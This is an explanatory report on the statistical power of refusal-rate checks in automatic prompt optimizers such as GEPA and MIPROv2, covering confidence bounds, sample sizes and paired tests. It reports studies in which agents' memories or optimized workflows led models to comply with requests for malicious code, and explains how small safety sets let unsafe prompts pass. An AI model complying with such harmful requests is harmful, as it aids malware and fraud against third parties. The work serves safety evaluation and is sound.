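# Statistical power of refusal-rate checks in automatic prompt optimization

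## How a prompt optimizer checks refusals, and how the check can err

When a product uses a language model, the developer places written instructions, called the prompt, before the user's message. Two prompts that ask for the same thing in different words can differ widely in how often the model gets the task right. A prompt optimizer is a program that searches for better wording. It repeatedly proposes new instructions, scores them on examples of the task and keeps the better ones, without changing the model.

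Models in products also refuse some requests, such as requests for working malware. Much of this behaviour comes from training, but the prompt affects it too, so a program that rewrites the prompt may change what the model refuses. A cautious developer therefore adds a safety check to the search, which tests each proposed prompt, or candidate, on a fixed list of harmful requests called the safety set. The refusal rate is the share of these requests that the system refuses, and the failure rate is one minus that share. Harmful compliance is often rare, so a system with an unsafe prompt can refuse every request in a small safety set, but testing more requests takes more time and money.

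### One round of the search

Suppose a company wants better instructions for a coding assistant. The optimizer runs the current prompt on a few coding tasks, then gives the transcripts to a language model and asks it to write improved instructions, called a candidate. The optimizer runs the candidate on the same tasks and compares the scores. If the candidate scores higher, the optimizer tests it on the safety set. The assistant receives each harmful request under the new instructions, and a grader (a keyword rule or a second language model) marks each reply as a refusal or not. The optimizer then keeps or drops the candidate and starts the next round. For now, we assume the grader makes no mistakes, although real graders do.

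GEPA (Genetic-Pareto), described in full by Agrawal, Tan and colleagues in *GEPA* (2025), is a widely discussed optimizer of this kind. It keeps a pool of prompts and picks one to improve, favouring prompts that hold the best score on many individual examples. It runs the chosen prompt, or parent, on a random batch of three training examples. A language model then reads the transcripts, the scores and any written feedback, such as compiler errors, and revises the instructions. The revised prompt must beat its parent on the same three examples, and *Beneath the Surface* (2026) makes explicit that a tie is not enough. Candidates that pass are scored on a validation set, which held between 45 examples (competition mathematics) and 300 (questions that need several documents). When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best validation average. With the small open model Qwen3 8B,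 whole searches took between 1,839 and 7,051 rollouts, most of them for validation. A rollout is one run of the system on one example, plus its scoring.

MIPROv2, the optimizer that Agrawal and colleagues used as their main comparison, is a later version of MIPRO, which *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (2024) introduced. MIPRO first writes candidate instructions and collects worked examples. It then uses a statistical model to predict which combinations will score well, tests them on small random batches, and updates the model after each trial. At intervals it takes the combination with the best average score so far and re-scores it on the full training set, which had 500 examples in that paper's experiments. It then selects the combination with the highest score on the full set. Agrawal and colleagues ran MIPROv2 on its "heavy" setting,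 with 18 candidate instructions, 18 sets of worked examples and 2,270 to 6,926 rollouts. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) ran it with only 25 examples to optimize and 25 to evaluate.

Neither procedure, as published, sends the system harmful requests unless the developer's own task data contain some, so the developer has to add the refusal check and decide where it goes. In GEPA, an efficient place is just after the three-example filter, because most of the computation for a candidate comes later. The check needs more than three requests, though. Three examples can be enough to show that new instructions help with a task the model often gets wrong, but a prompt that fails to refuse one harmful request in fifty will still refuse all the requests in a sample of three 94% of the time. *Batching the Reflective Optimization Loop* (2026) describes a version of GEPA that proposes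 several candidates in parallel and finishes in a third to a quarter of the time, so more candidates reach the check per hour.

### Gate or penalty

A refusal result can enter the optimizer's decision as a gate or as a penalty. With a gate, the developer fixes a limit, say no more than one failure in 50 requests, and the optimizer drops any candidate that exceeds it, however well it does the task. With a penalty, the failures become a term in the score:

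score = A − λF

Here A is task accuracy, F is the measured failure rate and λ is a weight that the developer chooses. With λ = 1, a candidate that gains five points of accuracy beats the current prompt even if its refusal failures rise by four points. Raising λ to 10 rules out that candidate but still accepts one that gains five points of accuracy and adds 0.4 points of failures. Any finite λ lets a large enough gain in accuracy outweigh a small enough rise in failures.

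PUPA, one of the tasks in Agrawal and colleagues, has a score of this mixed type. A system must pass a user's question to an untrusted model without leaking personal details, and the score combines answer quality with the amount of leakage. GEPA raised the score from 78.57 to 94.47 with GPT-4.1 Mini. Readers cannot tell from the total alone how much of the gain came from better answers and how much from fewer leaks.

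Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *Harmony Harness*, object to both designs. A weighted sum can accept a loss on one goal in return for an easier gain on the other. A hard threshold avoids this trade but reduces the problem to a search for a single goal, so it doesn't show how much the other goal would suffer as safety increases. They keep the two goals separate and run several searches in parallel, each with its own weights. Each search works on whichever goal has the larger weighted shortfall from the best value seen so far. Their experiments concern secure code, where the two goals often improved together, and don't show whether task skill and refusals would do the same.

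For a developer who wants to keep refusals above a floor, a gate has a practical advantage because the developer can calculate its error rates. A penalty adds chance variation in the safety-set results to the ranking. On 50 requests, one extra failure moves F by two points, which counts as much as two points of accuracy when λ = 1.

### Why refusals move when nobody intends it

An optimizer that scores prompts only on task performance can change the refusal rate without detecting it. Some instructions that raise task scores, such as "always give a complete answer", "never leave a field empty" and "do not ask the user to clarify", plausibly also lower refusals. These instructions contain nothing harmful, and a person reviewing the candidate prompt would probably approve them.

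People who work directly on safety can also get this wrong. *Enmo Safety* (2026) tested successive versions of a set of protective instructions and input checks. On GPT-5.3-Codex, direct harmful requests succeeded 3.3% of the time with the full set, up from 0.0% with no protection, although the success rate of attacks hidden in documents and web pages fell from 18.0% to 10.0%. The last version also told the model not to refuse automation requests over copyright, spam or reputational concerns. This clause did not increase measured harm, but it would matter if the input check missed a spam request. A small check can also miss a rise to 3.3%, because if that were the true rate, 50 requests would show no failures 19% of the time.

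Fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights rather than its prompt, offers an analogy. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined 138 versions of eight chat models, all fine-tuned on harmless data. Wherever refusals weakened, the model complied with harmful requests even though its internal states still separated them from harmless ones. If changing the prompt has a similar effect, a model's ability to recognize harmful requests under a candidate prompt does not ensure that it will refuse them.

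The best evidence on unintended loss of refusals comes from self-evolving agents, which act in several steps with tools and reuse what they learned from earlier tasks. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent, SE-Agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, work through 50 ordinary programming problems three times and summarize its experience in written memories. They then sent it 160 requests for malicious code, with and without the memories in its prompt. GPT-4o graded each reply from 0 to 10, and only a 0 counted as a refusal. Adding the memories lowered the refusal rate from 99.4% to 54.4% and raised the attack success rate from 0.6% to 20.6%.

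In counts, these percentages mean that the agent refused 159 requests before the change and 87 after, while successful attacks rose from 1 to 33. The other 40 replies after the change were neither refusals nor successful attacks. They count as failures if the failure rate is defined as one minus the refusal rate, but not if it is the attack success rate. The gap between these two measures can be much wider. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) includes an agent, DrugAgent, that explicitly refused only 8.7% of harmful requests but gave a successful harmful answer to only 1.3%. A developer has to decide which measure the gate limits before setting the limit.

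Shao and colleagues' 160 requests are enough to establish that refusals fell with that one set of memories, but they cannot show how often another run of the same agent would produce memories as damaging. A follow-up test is just as relevant to prompt optimization, because adding a sentence or two telling the agent to treat the memories only as reference material brought the refusal rate back up by more than twelve points, to 66.9%.

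Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, asked whether the effect is general. They gave seven models memories from only benign tasks (812 on websites and 269 in a simulated household), then tested them on three sets of harmful tasks with 100, 657 and 269 items. Attack success rose for every model on every set. For GPT-4o, it rose from 37% to 50% on the 100-item set and from 56.9% to 63.6% on the 657-item set. Some individual results are weak, such as Claude 4.5 Sonnet's rise from 17% to 23% on the 100-item set, which amounts to six tasks. A rise in all 21 comparisons is much harder to explain by chance, even though the models shared the same tasks.

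To find the cause, annotators read cases in which an agent had behaved safely without memories and unsafely with them. Most of the memories behind these reversals recorded how to carry out a task and contained no examples of stopping. This biased the agents towards action, even on tasks they should have declined. Memories of refusals reduced the success rate of both attacks and harmless tasks.

Zhao and colleagues also ran a control that suggests rewriting alone does little to weaken safety. They removed the memories and had GPT-4o lengthen the system instructions by the same amount, keeping the original safety requirements intact. GPT-4o's attack success rate on the 100-item set was then 38%, compared with 37% originally and 51% with memories from the online version of the experiment. But an optimizer also selects prompts by task score, which this control did not test.

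The main results of both studies concern memory. Applying them to prompt optimization is an inference, based on the fact that memories reach the model as text in its prompt and an optimizer also changes that text. A separate experiment by Shao and colleagues is the nearest case to prompt optimization. They ran AFlow, a program that searches for better arrangements of model calls, for 20 iterations on coding tasks with Qwen2.5-72B. The best arrangement it found generated three answers and picked one. That change seems harmless, but refusals on the same 160 requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because the selection step tended to pick the more detailed answer. This search did keep whatever raised the task score, though the winning change was to the workflow and not just to the wording. *SEABench* (2026) found a similar pattern in a larger sample. Self-evolving agents had 1,105 safety failures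 in 3,435 attempts (32%), against 833 (24%) for the same agents without evolution, though those failures cover more than refusals.

Few studies have measured refusals before and after an ordinary run of GEPA or MIPROv2, so how often ordinary prompt optimization weakens refusals, and by how much, is largely unknown. The evaluations that introduced the two optimizers measured only task performance. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* ran MIPROv2 in the usual way and found that, for one of its two tasks, the optimized prompt matched human values less well than the original, but it measured agreement with stated values rather than refusals. Task scores cannot substitute for measuring refusals. Among the science agents in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, safety got worse alongside both higher and lower accuracy, and one agent gained 14 points of accuracy with no change in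 attack success.

### True rate, measured rate and the luck of the draw

A collapse like SE-Agent's is easy to detect, unlike a small drop in the refusal rate. At a refusal rate of 54.4%, testing five harmful requests would expose at least one failure to refuse about 95% of the time.

Take a candidate with a true failure rate of 2%: over the whole population of harmful requests from which the developer drew the safety set, it complies with one in fifty. The measured rate is the share of failures on the requests the developer actually ran, and sampling error is the gap between the two that comes from which requests happened to be in the sample. If the safety set holds 50 independent requests, the chance that the candidate refuses them all is

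0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

If the true failure rate is 2%, a sample of 50 gives a measured rate of zero in 36% of cases, the correct 2% in 37%, 4% in 19%, and 6% or more in the remaining 8%. The standard error, which measures how far a result typically falls from the true value, is √(0.02 × 0.98 / 50), or about two percentage points, which is as large as the failure rate itself.

A gate accepts or rejects a candidate prompt based on its measured failure rate. Suppose the developer permits a true failure rate of up to 1%. The null hypothesis, which is assumed until the data count against it, is that the candidate is within this limit. The significance level is the highest probability of rejecting a candidate that is within the limit. Power is the probability of detecting an effect of a stated size when it exists, which here means rejecting a candidate whose true failure rate is 2%. A false alarm is the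 rejection of an acceptable candidate, and a false pass is the acceptance of one whose true failure rate is above the limit. The numbers for 50 requests are as follows.

| The gate rejects after | False alarm (true rate 1%) | False pass (true rate 2%) | Power (true rate 2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more failures | 39% | 36% | 64% |
| 2 or more failures | 9% | 74% | 26% |
| 3 or more failures | 1% | 92% | 8% |

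None of these gates works well. The strictest rejects 39% of candidates exactly at the limit and still passes more than a third of those at twice the limit. With the number of requests fixed, loosening it would reject fewer candidates at the limit but pass more of those above it.

Only the last row meets the 5% significance level customary in science. That level limits how often researchers report effects that do not exist. Here the null hypothesis is that the candidate is safe, so the level limits how often safe candidates are rejected, and a prompt that fails twice as often as permitted still has a 92% chance of passing. A developer who cares more about false passes can instead presume the candidate unsafe until the data show otherwise, which makes the significance level a limit on false passes. Even a perfect score on 50 requests would then miss the 5% level, because a candidate that fails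 2% of the time would get one 36% of the time.

The two errors also harm different people. A false alarm wastes a good candidate and the rollouts spent on it, and users miss out on a somewhat better product. The loss is usually modest because the optimizer can propose another candidate in the next round, but a check that rejects too many acceptable prompts can stall the search and tempt the developer to loosen the check. A false pass first harms the targets of the malware or fraud, who had no say in how many requests the developer ran. The developer may learn of the error only after release. Later candidates may also inherit the faulty prompt's wording, because a candidate that passes joins the pool. And since the optimizer keeps the prompts that score best, those prompts will tend to have scored well partly by luck, a tendency known as the winner's curse.

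## What a clean result on one prompt shows

A clean result means that a candidate refused every request in the safety set. This makes a high failure rate implausible, since a candidate that fails often would rarely refuse them all, but it doesn't prove that the candidate is safe. A developer can use the number of requests to calculate an upper confidence bound, which lies above the true failure rate with a stated probability, usually 95%.

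### The rule of three

Suppose a candidate's true failure rate is p, and the developer draws n harmful requests independently from the population of interest. The candidate refuses each one with probability 1 − p, so it refuses all of them with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

With 50 requests, this probability is 61% for a candidate that fails 1% of the time, 8% for one that fails 5% of the time and 0.5% for one that fails 10% of the time. To find the 95% upper bound, the developer looks for the failure rate at which a clean result would have a probability of exactly 5%:

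(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 50 requests, p is 5.8%. A candidate with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of refusing all 50.

The rule of three is a shortcut for the same calculation. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is roughly 3/n.

| Requests, all refused | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
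|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.58% |

Drug safety staff use the same rule when a side effect never appears in a trial. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require it, and it can make an unobserved side effect seem more frequent than it is. The same caution applies to refusals. The bound after ten clean requests is as high as 26% because the sample is so small, and it is not an estimate that the candidate fails a quarter of the time.

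A developer can use the bound as a gate by setting a limit in advance and accepting only candidates whose bound is below it. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) describes a test of this form for an automatic evaluator. The limit on wrongly admitted components was 20%. None of 20 components got through, which gave an upper bound of 13.9%, so the evaluator passed. To pass with a 1% limit on failures to refuse, a candidate needs a clean result on 299 requests.

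The 95% describes the method, not the particular candidate. Over many fresh samples, bounds calculated this way lie above the true rate at least 95% of the time. The chance that a candidate with a clean result is unsafe also depends on how common unsafe candidates are. If one candidate in ten fails 2% of the time and the others fail 0.5% of the time, a clean result on 50 requests lowers the chance that the candidate is one of the worse ones from 10% to 5%. If half of all candidates failed 2% of the time, the same result would lower that chance from 50% to 32%.

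The formula also requires n to be the number of independent requests. In *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026), a rule that agents never broke in 456 runs has a bound of 2.6% based on its 114 separate tasks. Counting every run would lower the bound to 0.66%.

### When the candidate fails some requests

The Clopper-Pearson bound extends this reasoning to results with failures. If a candidate fails k of n requests, the upper bound is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would have a 5% probability. With k = 0, this is the formula above.

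Take one failure in 50, a measured rate of 2%. A candidate can have at most one failure in two ways. It refuses everything, with probability (1 − p)⁵⁰, or it fails exactly one request, which can be any of the 50, with probability 50p(1 − p)⁴⁹. The bound is the value of p that solves

(1 − p)⁵⁰ + 50p(1 − p)⁴⁹ = 0.05

No simple formula gives p, but trial and error or one line of code in statistical software can find it quickly. The left side is 19% at p = 6% and 8.3% at p = 8%. It reaches 5% at p = 9.1%, which is the bound. A single failure raises the bound from 5.8% to 9.1%, and a second raises it to 12.1%. With 300 requests, one failure gives a bound of 1.6%.

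A gate requires only an upper bound, but researchers usually report a two-sided interval, which splits the 5% error between the two ends and so has a higher upper limit. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates a two-sided interval for a result in Anthropic's Claude 2 model card, where 4 of 328 harmful prompts received a response worse than a standard refusal. The measured rate is 1.2%, and the exact 95% interval runs from 0.33% to 3.09%. The one-sided upper bound for the same counts is 2.8%. Developers rarely publish the counts needed for this calculation. In nine public documents on frontier models, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of failures and trials.

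### Why the usual error bars fail near zero

The error bars in most textbooks and evaluation reports come from a different formula. It takes the measured rate, p̂, and adds and subtracts about two standard errors:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

This is the normal-approximation or Wald interval. It relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that averages of many independent observations approximately follow a bell curve, and it uses the measured rate to estimate how much the measurement varies. If a candidate refuses all 50 requests, p̂ is zero, the square root is zero, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. The interval also has zero width when the measured rate is 100%. When the true failure rate is 2%, about 36% of samples of 50 contain no failures, and the interval misses the true rate in all of them.

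The formula is still inaccurate with one failure in 50. The interval runs from −1.9% to 5.9%, even though a failure rate can't be negative. The one-sided version gives an upper bound of 5.3%, but a candidate with that true failure rate would have at most one failure about 25% of the time, rather than the 5% expected of a 95% bound.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue against the formula more generally in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. They tested intervals based on the central limit theorem on small, specialized benchmarks and found that the error bars were usually far too narrow. They accept the formula for benchmarks with thousands of examples and, for smaller ones, recommend frequentist and Bayesian replacements that are easy to compute. Their full title warns against using it with fewer than a few hundred datapoints. For refusals, the formula can fail on larger samples too,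 because the number of failures matters as well as the number of requests. A candidate that fails 0.1% of the time has a 37% chance of a clean result on 1,000 requests, and the interval then has zero width again.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) compares specific replacements in more recent simulations. Arawjo generated pass/fail data at twelve true rates from 2% to 98%, on sets of up to 100 items, and measured the coverage of each kind of 95% interval, meaning how often it contained the true rate. The data could represent right answers or refusals, since the formulas use only the counts.

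| Interval | Average coverage | Worst coverage | Average width (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 82.6% | 16.6% | 18.2 |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% | 20.9 |
| Jeffreys | 95.6% | 89.0% | 20.2 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 97.6% | 95.0% | 23.0 |

The Wilson interval includes every candidate rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured rate, but it calculates the standard error from the candidate rate rather than the measured one, so it has a positive width even when nothing fails. *Not the Same Protector* (2026), a study of whether chat models intervene to protect a user, used it for this reason and obtained an upper limit of 11.4% for 0 failures in 30. The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian and starts from a neutral prior belief about the rate, then updates that belief with the data. Bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the collected results, does no better than the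 normal approximation here, because resampling a set that contains only refusals yields only refusals.

Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for a single pass rate. Anglin ran similar simulations at rates from 50% to 95% in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) and also found the normal approximation unreliable, with coverage of 60% or less on some small samples. Anglin considers the Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals reasonable but prefers the Agresti-Coull interval, which adds two successes and two failures to the data before applying the normal approximation.

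For a safety gate, Clopper-Pearson is the better choice even though its intervals are wider. Wilson intervals have good coverage on average, but their coverage is too low in some cases, including when the result is clean. For 0 in 50, the one-sided Wilson bound is 5.1%, yet a candidate with that failure rate would get a clean result 7% of the time, which is too often for a developer who has promised an error of at most 5%.

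### How far a clean result should change a belief

In the same paper, Kaur works out which safety claims a test of a given size can support. Kaur starts from (1 − p)ⁿ, the probability that an unsafe system passes a gate that permits no failures, and calls this outcome false certification.

| True failure rate | 250 requests | 520 | 2,100 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
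| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 60.7% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 0.001% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 95.1% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The columns for 250, 520 and 2,100 prompts match the sizes of XSTest, AdvBench and a subset of SafetyBench, three public test suites. Seven of the eight suites in the audit have at least 299 prompts, the number needed to keep false certification below 5% when the failure rate is 1%. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the number needed rises to 2,995, and none of the eight suites is that large.

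Kaur also simulated each suite's power to detect that one system fails half as often as another. With failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, power ranged from 14.9% for XSTest to 59.3% for SafetyBench. It was 22.6% for AdvBench and 18.7% for HarmBench, which has 400 prompts. Reaching 80% would take about 3,679 prompts for each system. If the worse system failed 8% of the time, half the suites would have adequate power. Comparing two systems is harder than bounding the failure rate of one, so a suite with too little power for a comparison can still be large enough to certify a 1% limit.

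These figures reflect the sizes of the suites, not their quality. Kaur assumed the same failure rates for every suite, basing them on published estimates. The suites at the two ends of the range don't test refusals of harmful requests, because XSTest's 250 safe prompts measure excessive refusal and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice quiz.

To measure how much a result should change someone's mind, Kaur compares two hypotheses: that the system has an elevated failure rate, and that it has an acceptable rate half as high. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. Multiplying the prior odds that the system is unsafe by this ratio gives the new odds. For a clean result, the ratio is

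[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]ⁿ

where p₁ is the elevated rate and p₀ the acceptable one. For 520 requests and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, it is 0.77, so even odds that the system is unsafe would fall only to 0.77 to 1. At rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean result on 138 requests halves the odds, 458 requests cut them by a factor of ten and 915 by a factor of a hundred. The right factor depends on the stakes. Someone who starts from even odds and regards releasing an unsafe system as a hundred times as costly as a needless delay should demand a factor of a hundred.

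The required number of requests is inversely proportional to the failure rate, so for any fixed number of requests there is a rate below which a clean result cannot change the odds enough. Kaur assumes a ceiling of 100,000 independent trials and requires only that a clean result halve the odds. The boundary is then an elevated rate of about 0.0014%, or one failure in 70,000 requests. For rarer harms, Kaur concludes that evaluators should stop asking for larger test sets and look for other kinds of evidence. A prompt optimizer reaches the boundary at a much higher failure rate because it can test each candidate on so few requests. The boundary is about 0.46% with 300 requests and about 2.7% with 50. A stricter grader can help by counting borderline replies as failures, which raises the rate the check has to detect.

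This limit applies to plain testing, in which each trial is an independent draw. Several methods try to get round it by steering sampling towards rare failures. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, periodically move the sampling budget to partly written replies that look likely to become harmful, and get more reliable estimates than direct sampling does. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) targets probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. These methods mostly measure something other than the failure rate on a safety set. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) points out that safety depends both on which requests arrive and on how a model's replies to one request vary. For some requests, harmful replies appeared only after 10,000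 or more samples. Some of the methods also use the model's internal activations, which developers who rent a model from another company usually cannot access.

### When a clean result is strong evidence

Kaur argues against dismissing clean results altogether. If failures are fairly common in unsafe systems, finding none is surprising and therefore informative. Kaur measures evidence in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds. With 520 requests and rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean result carries 3.8 bits and a single failure carries 2.8. At rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the failure carries more, with 0.63 bits compared with 0.38 for the clean result. The two are equal when the higher rate is about 0.13%.

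The comparison at 1% is less striking than it sounds, because a single failure there also points towards safety. In 520 requests, a system that fails 1% of the time would average 5.2 failures and one that fails 0.5% of the time would average 2.6, so one failure is closer to the safer system's average. The claim is more convincing at elevated rates between 0.13% and 0.27%, where a failure counts against the system but a clean result still outweighs it. At 0.2%, for example, the clean result carries 0.75 bits towards safety and the failure 0.25 bits towards danger. A clean result does almost nothing to support the claim that a system can never produce some output, whereas one reproduced failure refutes it.

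### Requests that separate safe prompts from unsafe ones

Adding requests is not the only way to get more evidence from a check. The likelihood ratio depends on the gap between how often an unsafe system fails a request and how often a safe one does. Kaur writes these two rates as q₁ and q₀ and defines the evidence from one clean trial, in bits, as

κ = |log₂[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]|

If a test elicits harm from 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, a single clean trial provides 3.17 bits of evidence that a system is safe. With ordinary requests that elicit harm from unsafe systems 0.1% of the time and from safe ones 0.05% of the time, it would take about 4,400 clean trials to get the same amount of evidence. If the test succeeds against 90% of both kinds, κ is zero, and a clean result doesn't help distinguish safe systems from unsafe ones. A test with a high attack success rate therefore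 isn't necessarily informative. Kaur chose these rates to illustrate the formula, not to describe any real test.

A blatant request that every candidate refuses makes a safety set more expensive to run and adds almost no evidence. If weak prompts fail a borderline request 20% of the time and sound ones fail it 2% of the time, a refusal gives 0.29 bits of evidence that the candidate is sound. That is about forty times as much as a refusal gives when the failure rates are 1% and 0.5%. To find such borderline requests, a developer needs a system known to be unsafe, which Kaur calls a positive control. In prompt optimization, the developer can easily build one by deliberately weakening the current prompt, then see which requests it starts to fail.

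When requests are selected this way, a 1% bound on the failure rate applies only to borderline requests. The rate over all harmful requests may be much lower, or higher if the selection misses some type of harm. Public sets have a similar problem. Prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled 9,089 real user queries, though Kaur notes that those queries represent ordinary use, not deliberate attacks.

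### The cost of demanding a perfect score

A developer who wants to certify a 1% limit could require a clean result on 299 requests. This rule holds false passes below 5%, but it also rejects many good candidates. A candidate with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, refuses all 299 requests with probability

0.995²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.22

so the gate rejects it about 78% of the time. Even a candidate that fails only 0.1% of the time has a 26% chance of rejection. If most sound candidates fail between 0.1% and 0.5% of the time, the gate will throw out a large share of the optimizer's useful work.

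Testing more requests and allowing a few failures reduces these false alarms without weakening the certificate. The developer sets the number of requests and the number of allowed failures before the check. In each row of the following table, a candidate that fails 1% of the time has at most a 5% chance of passing.

| Failures permitted | Requests needed | Chance of rejecting a candidate with a true rate of 0.5% |
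|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 78% |
| 1 | 473 | 68% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 43% |
| 12 | 1,941 | 18% |

Cutting false alarms from 78% to 18% takes more than six times as many requests. The last row uses 1,941 requests for a single candidate, which is more than the 1,839 rollouts in the entire shortest GEPA search with Qwen3 8B.

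## Detecting a drop from the current prompt

Certifying a candidate against a fixed limit takes hundreds or thousands of requests. Showing that it refuses about as often as the developer's current prompt usually takes at least as many, because chance affects two measured rates instead of one and the developer is looking for a small difference between them.

### How many requests a comparison needs

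Suppose the developer tests each prompt on its own random sample of n harmful requests. Let r₁ be the true refusal rate of the current prompt and r₂ that of the candidate. The standard error of the measured drop is

√{[r₁(1 − r₁) + r₂(1 − r₂)] / n}

A one-sided test at the 5% level reports a drop when the measured drop exceeds 1.645 standard errors, because chance alone produces a larger one only 5% of the time. If the true drop were exactly that large, the measured drop would fall short half the time and the test would miss it. For 80% power, the true drop has to be a further 0.842 standard errors larger. Setting r₁ − r₂ equal to 2.487 standard errors and solving for n gives

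n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [r₁(1 − r₁) + r₂(1 − r₂)] / (r₁ − r₂)²

| Refusal rate falls | Requests per prompt | Expected failures, current prompt | Expected failures, candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| from 99.5% to 99% | about 3,680 | 18 | 37 |
| from 99% to 98% | about 1,820 | 18 | 36 |
| from 99% to 97% | about 600 | 6 | 18 |
| from 95% to 90% | about 340 | 17 | 34 |

The first row matches Kaur's estimate for failure rates of 0.5% and 1%. In three of the four rows, the candidate fails twice as often as the current prompt, and the developer needs enough requests to see about 18 failures from the current prompt and 36 from the candidate. Collecting that many failures takes longer when the current prompt fails less often.

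The formula relies on the bell-curve approximation, so it overstates the power of very small checks. With 50 requests per prompt, a test suited to small counts, Fisher's exact test, shows a significant drop only if the candidate fails at least five requests, even if the current prompt fails none. A candidate with a 2% failure rate fails that many about 0.3% of the time.

### Running both prompts on the same requests

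The developer can often use fewer requests by testing both prompts on the same set. Some requests are harder to refuse than others, and sharing the set prevents one prompt from getting more of the hard ones by chance. Each request then has one of four outcomes: the model refuses it with both prompts, with neither, with the current prompt but not the candidate (a new failure), or with the candidate but not the current prompt (a repair).

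Requests with the same outcome under both prompts don't show which prompt is safer. McNemar's test (1947) therefore uses only the discordant requests, meaning the new failures and the repairs. If the prompts are equally safe, a discordant request is as likely to be a new failure as a repair. With b new failures and c repairs, the one-sided p-value is the chance of at least b heads in b + c fair coin tosses.

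Five new failures and no repairs give a p-value of (1/2)⁵, or 3.1%, which is significant at the 5% level. Four new failures and no repairs give 6.3%, which is not significant. If there is one repair, significance requires seven new failures. These thresholds are the same whether the safety set holds 50 requests or 5,000.

When the rate falls from 99% to 98%, the drop is easiest to detect if every change is a new failure, so that only 1% of requests are discordant. The test needs at least five discordant requests, and about 670 requests give an 80% chance of finding that many. That is just over a third of the 1,820 requests that separate samples would need.

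Now suppose that the two prompts fail on unrelated requests. New failures then make up 0.99 × 0.02 = 1.98% of requests and repairs 0.01 × 0.98 = 0.98%. For a true drop Δ and a discordant share d, the usual approximation for the number of requests is

n = [1.645√d + 0.842√(d − Δ²)]² / Δ²

With Δ = 1% and d = 2.96%, n is about 1,830, so pairing barely reduces the sample size. If repairs make up 0.5% of requests and new failures 1.5%, n is about 1,230.

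The exact test described above is conservative because its possible p-values are so far apart. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* finds that it has considerably less power than the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. Under mid-p, four new failures and no repairs give a p-value of 3.1%, and about 550 requests are enough in the best case. *TRIAGE*, a review of methods for evaluating clinical AI, describes mid-p as commonly preferred for small and moderate samples.

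### How often refusals change in both directions

A large change to a system can add many refusals as well as remove many. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) compares refusals with and without tools for seven models that accept images, on three safety benchmarks. In all 21 comparisons, the models lost more refusals than they gained when given tools, but they gained many. On one benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 228 refusals and gained 96, so 324 outcomes changed for a net loss of 132. On another, Kimi K2.5 lost 236 and gained 192.

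*Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) reports the opposite extreme, with only two to four discordant results out of 953 in each comparison of safety outcomes. Speculative decoding speeds up generation by having a small model draft text and a larger one check it, which should leave the output nearly unchanged.

A small edit to a prompt probably falls between these cases, but neither study tested one. The developer can count discordant requests in the first few rounds and use their share to plan later checks.

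Results on task accuracy also show that many individual answers can change while the net change stays small. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original. The median share of individual answers that changed was about five times the median net change in accuracy. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of these they got different items right. Changes in refusals can cancel out in the same way. If a candidate prompt makes the model stop refusing ten fraud requests and start refusing ten weapons requests, the refusal rate stays the same and McNemar's test finds no drop.

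### Why "no significant drop" does not show safety

We can use McNemar's test as an alarm test, rejecting a candidate if the test finds a significant drop and accepting it otherwise. This limits false alarms to 5% but sets no limit on false passes.

With 50 shared requests, the alarm goes off only if there are at least five new failures. A candidate that fails an extra 4% of requests and repairs none will have fewer than five new failures 95% of the time, so the gate will accept it that often. With only four requests, five new failures are impossible, so the gate would accept every candidate, however unsafe. A developer who cuts the safety set to save money therefore makes the gate easier to pass.

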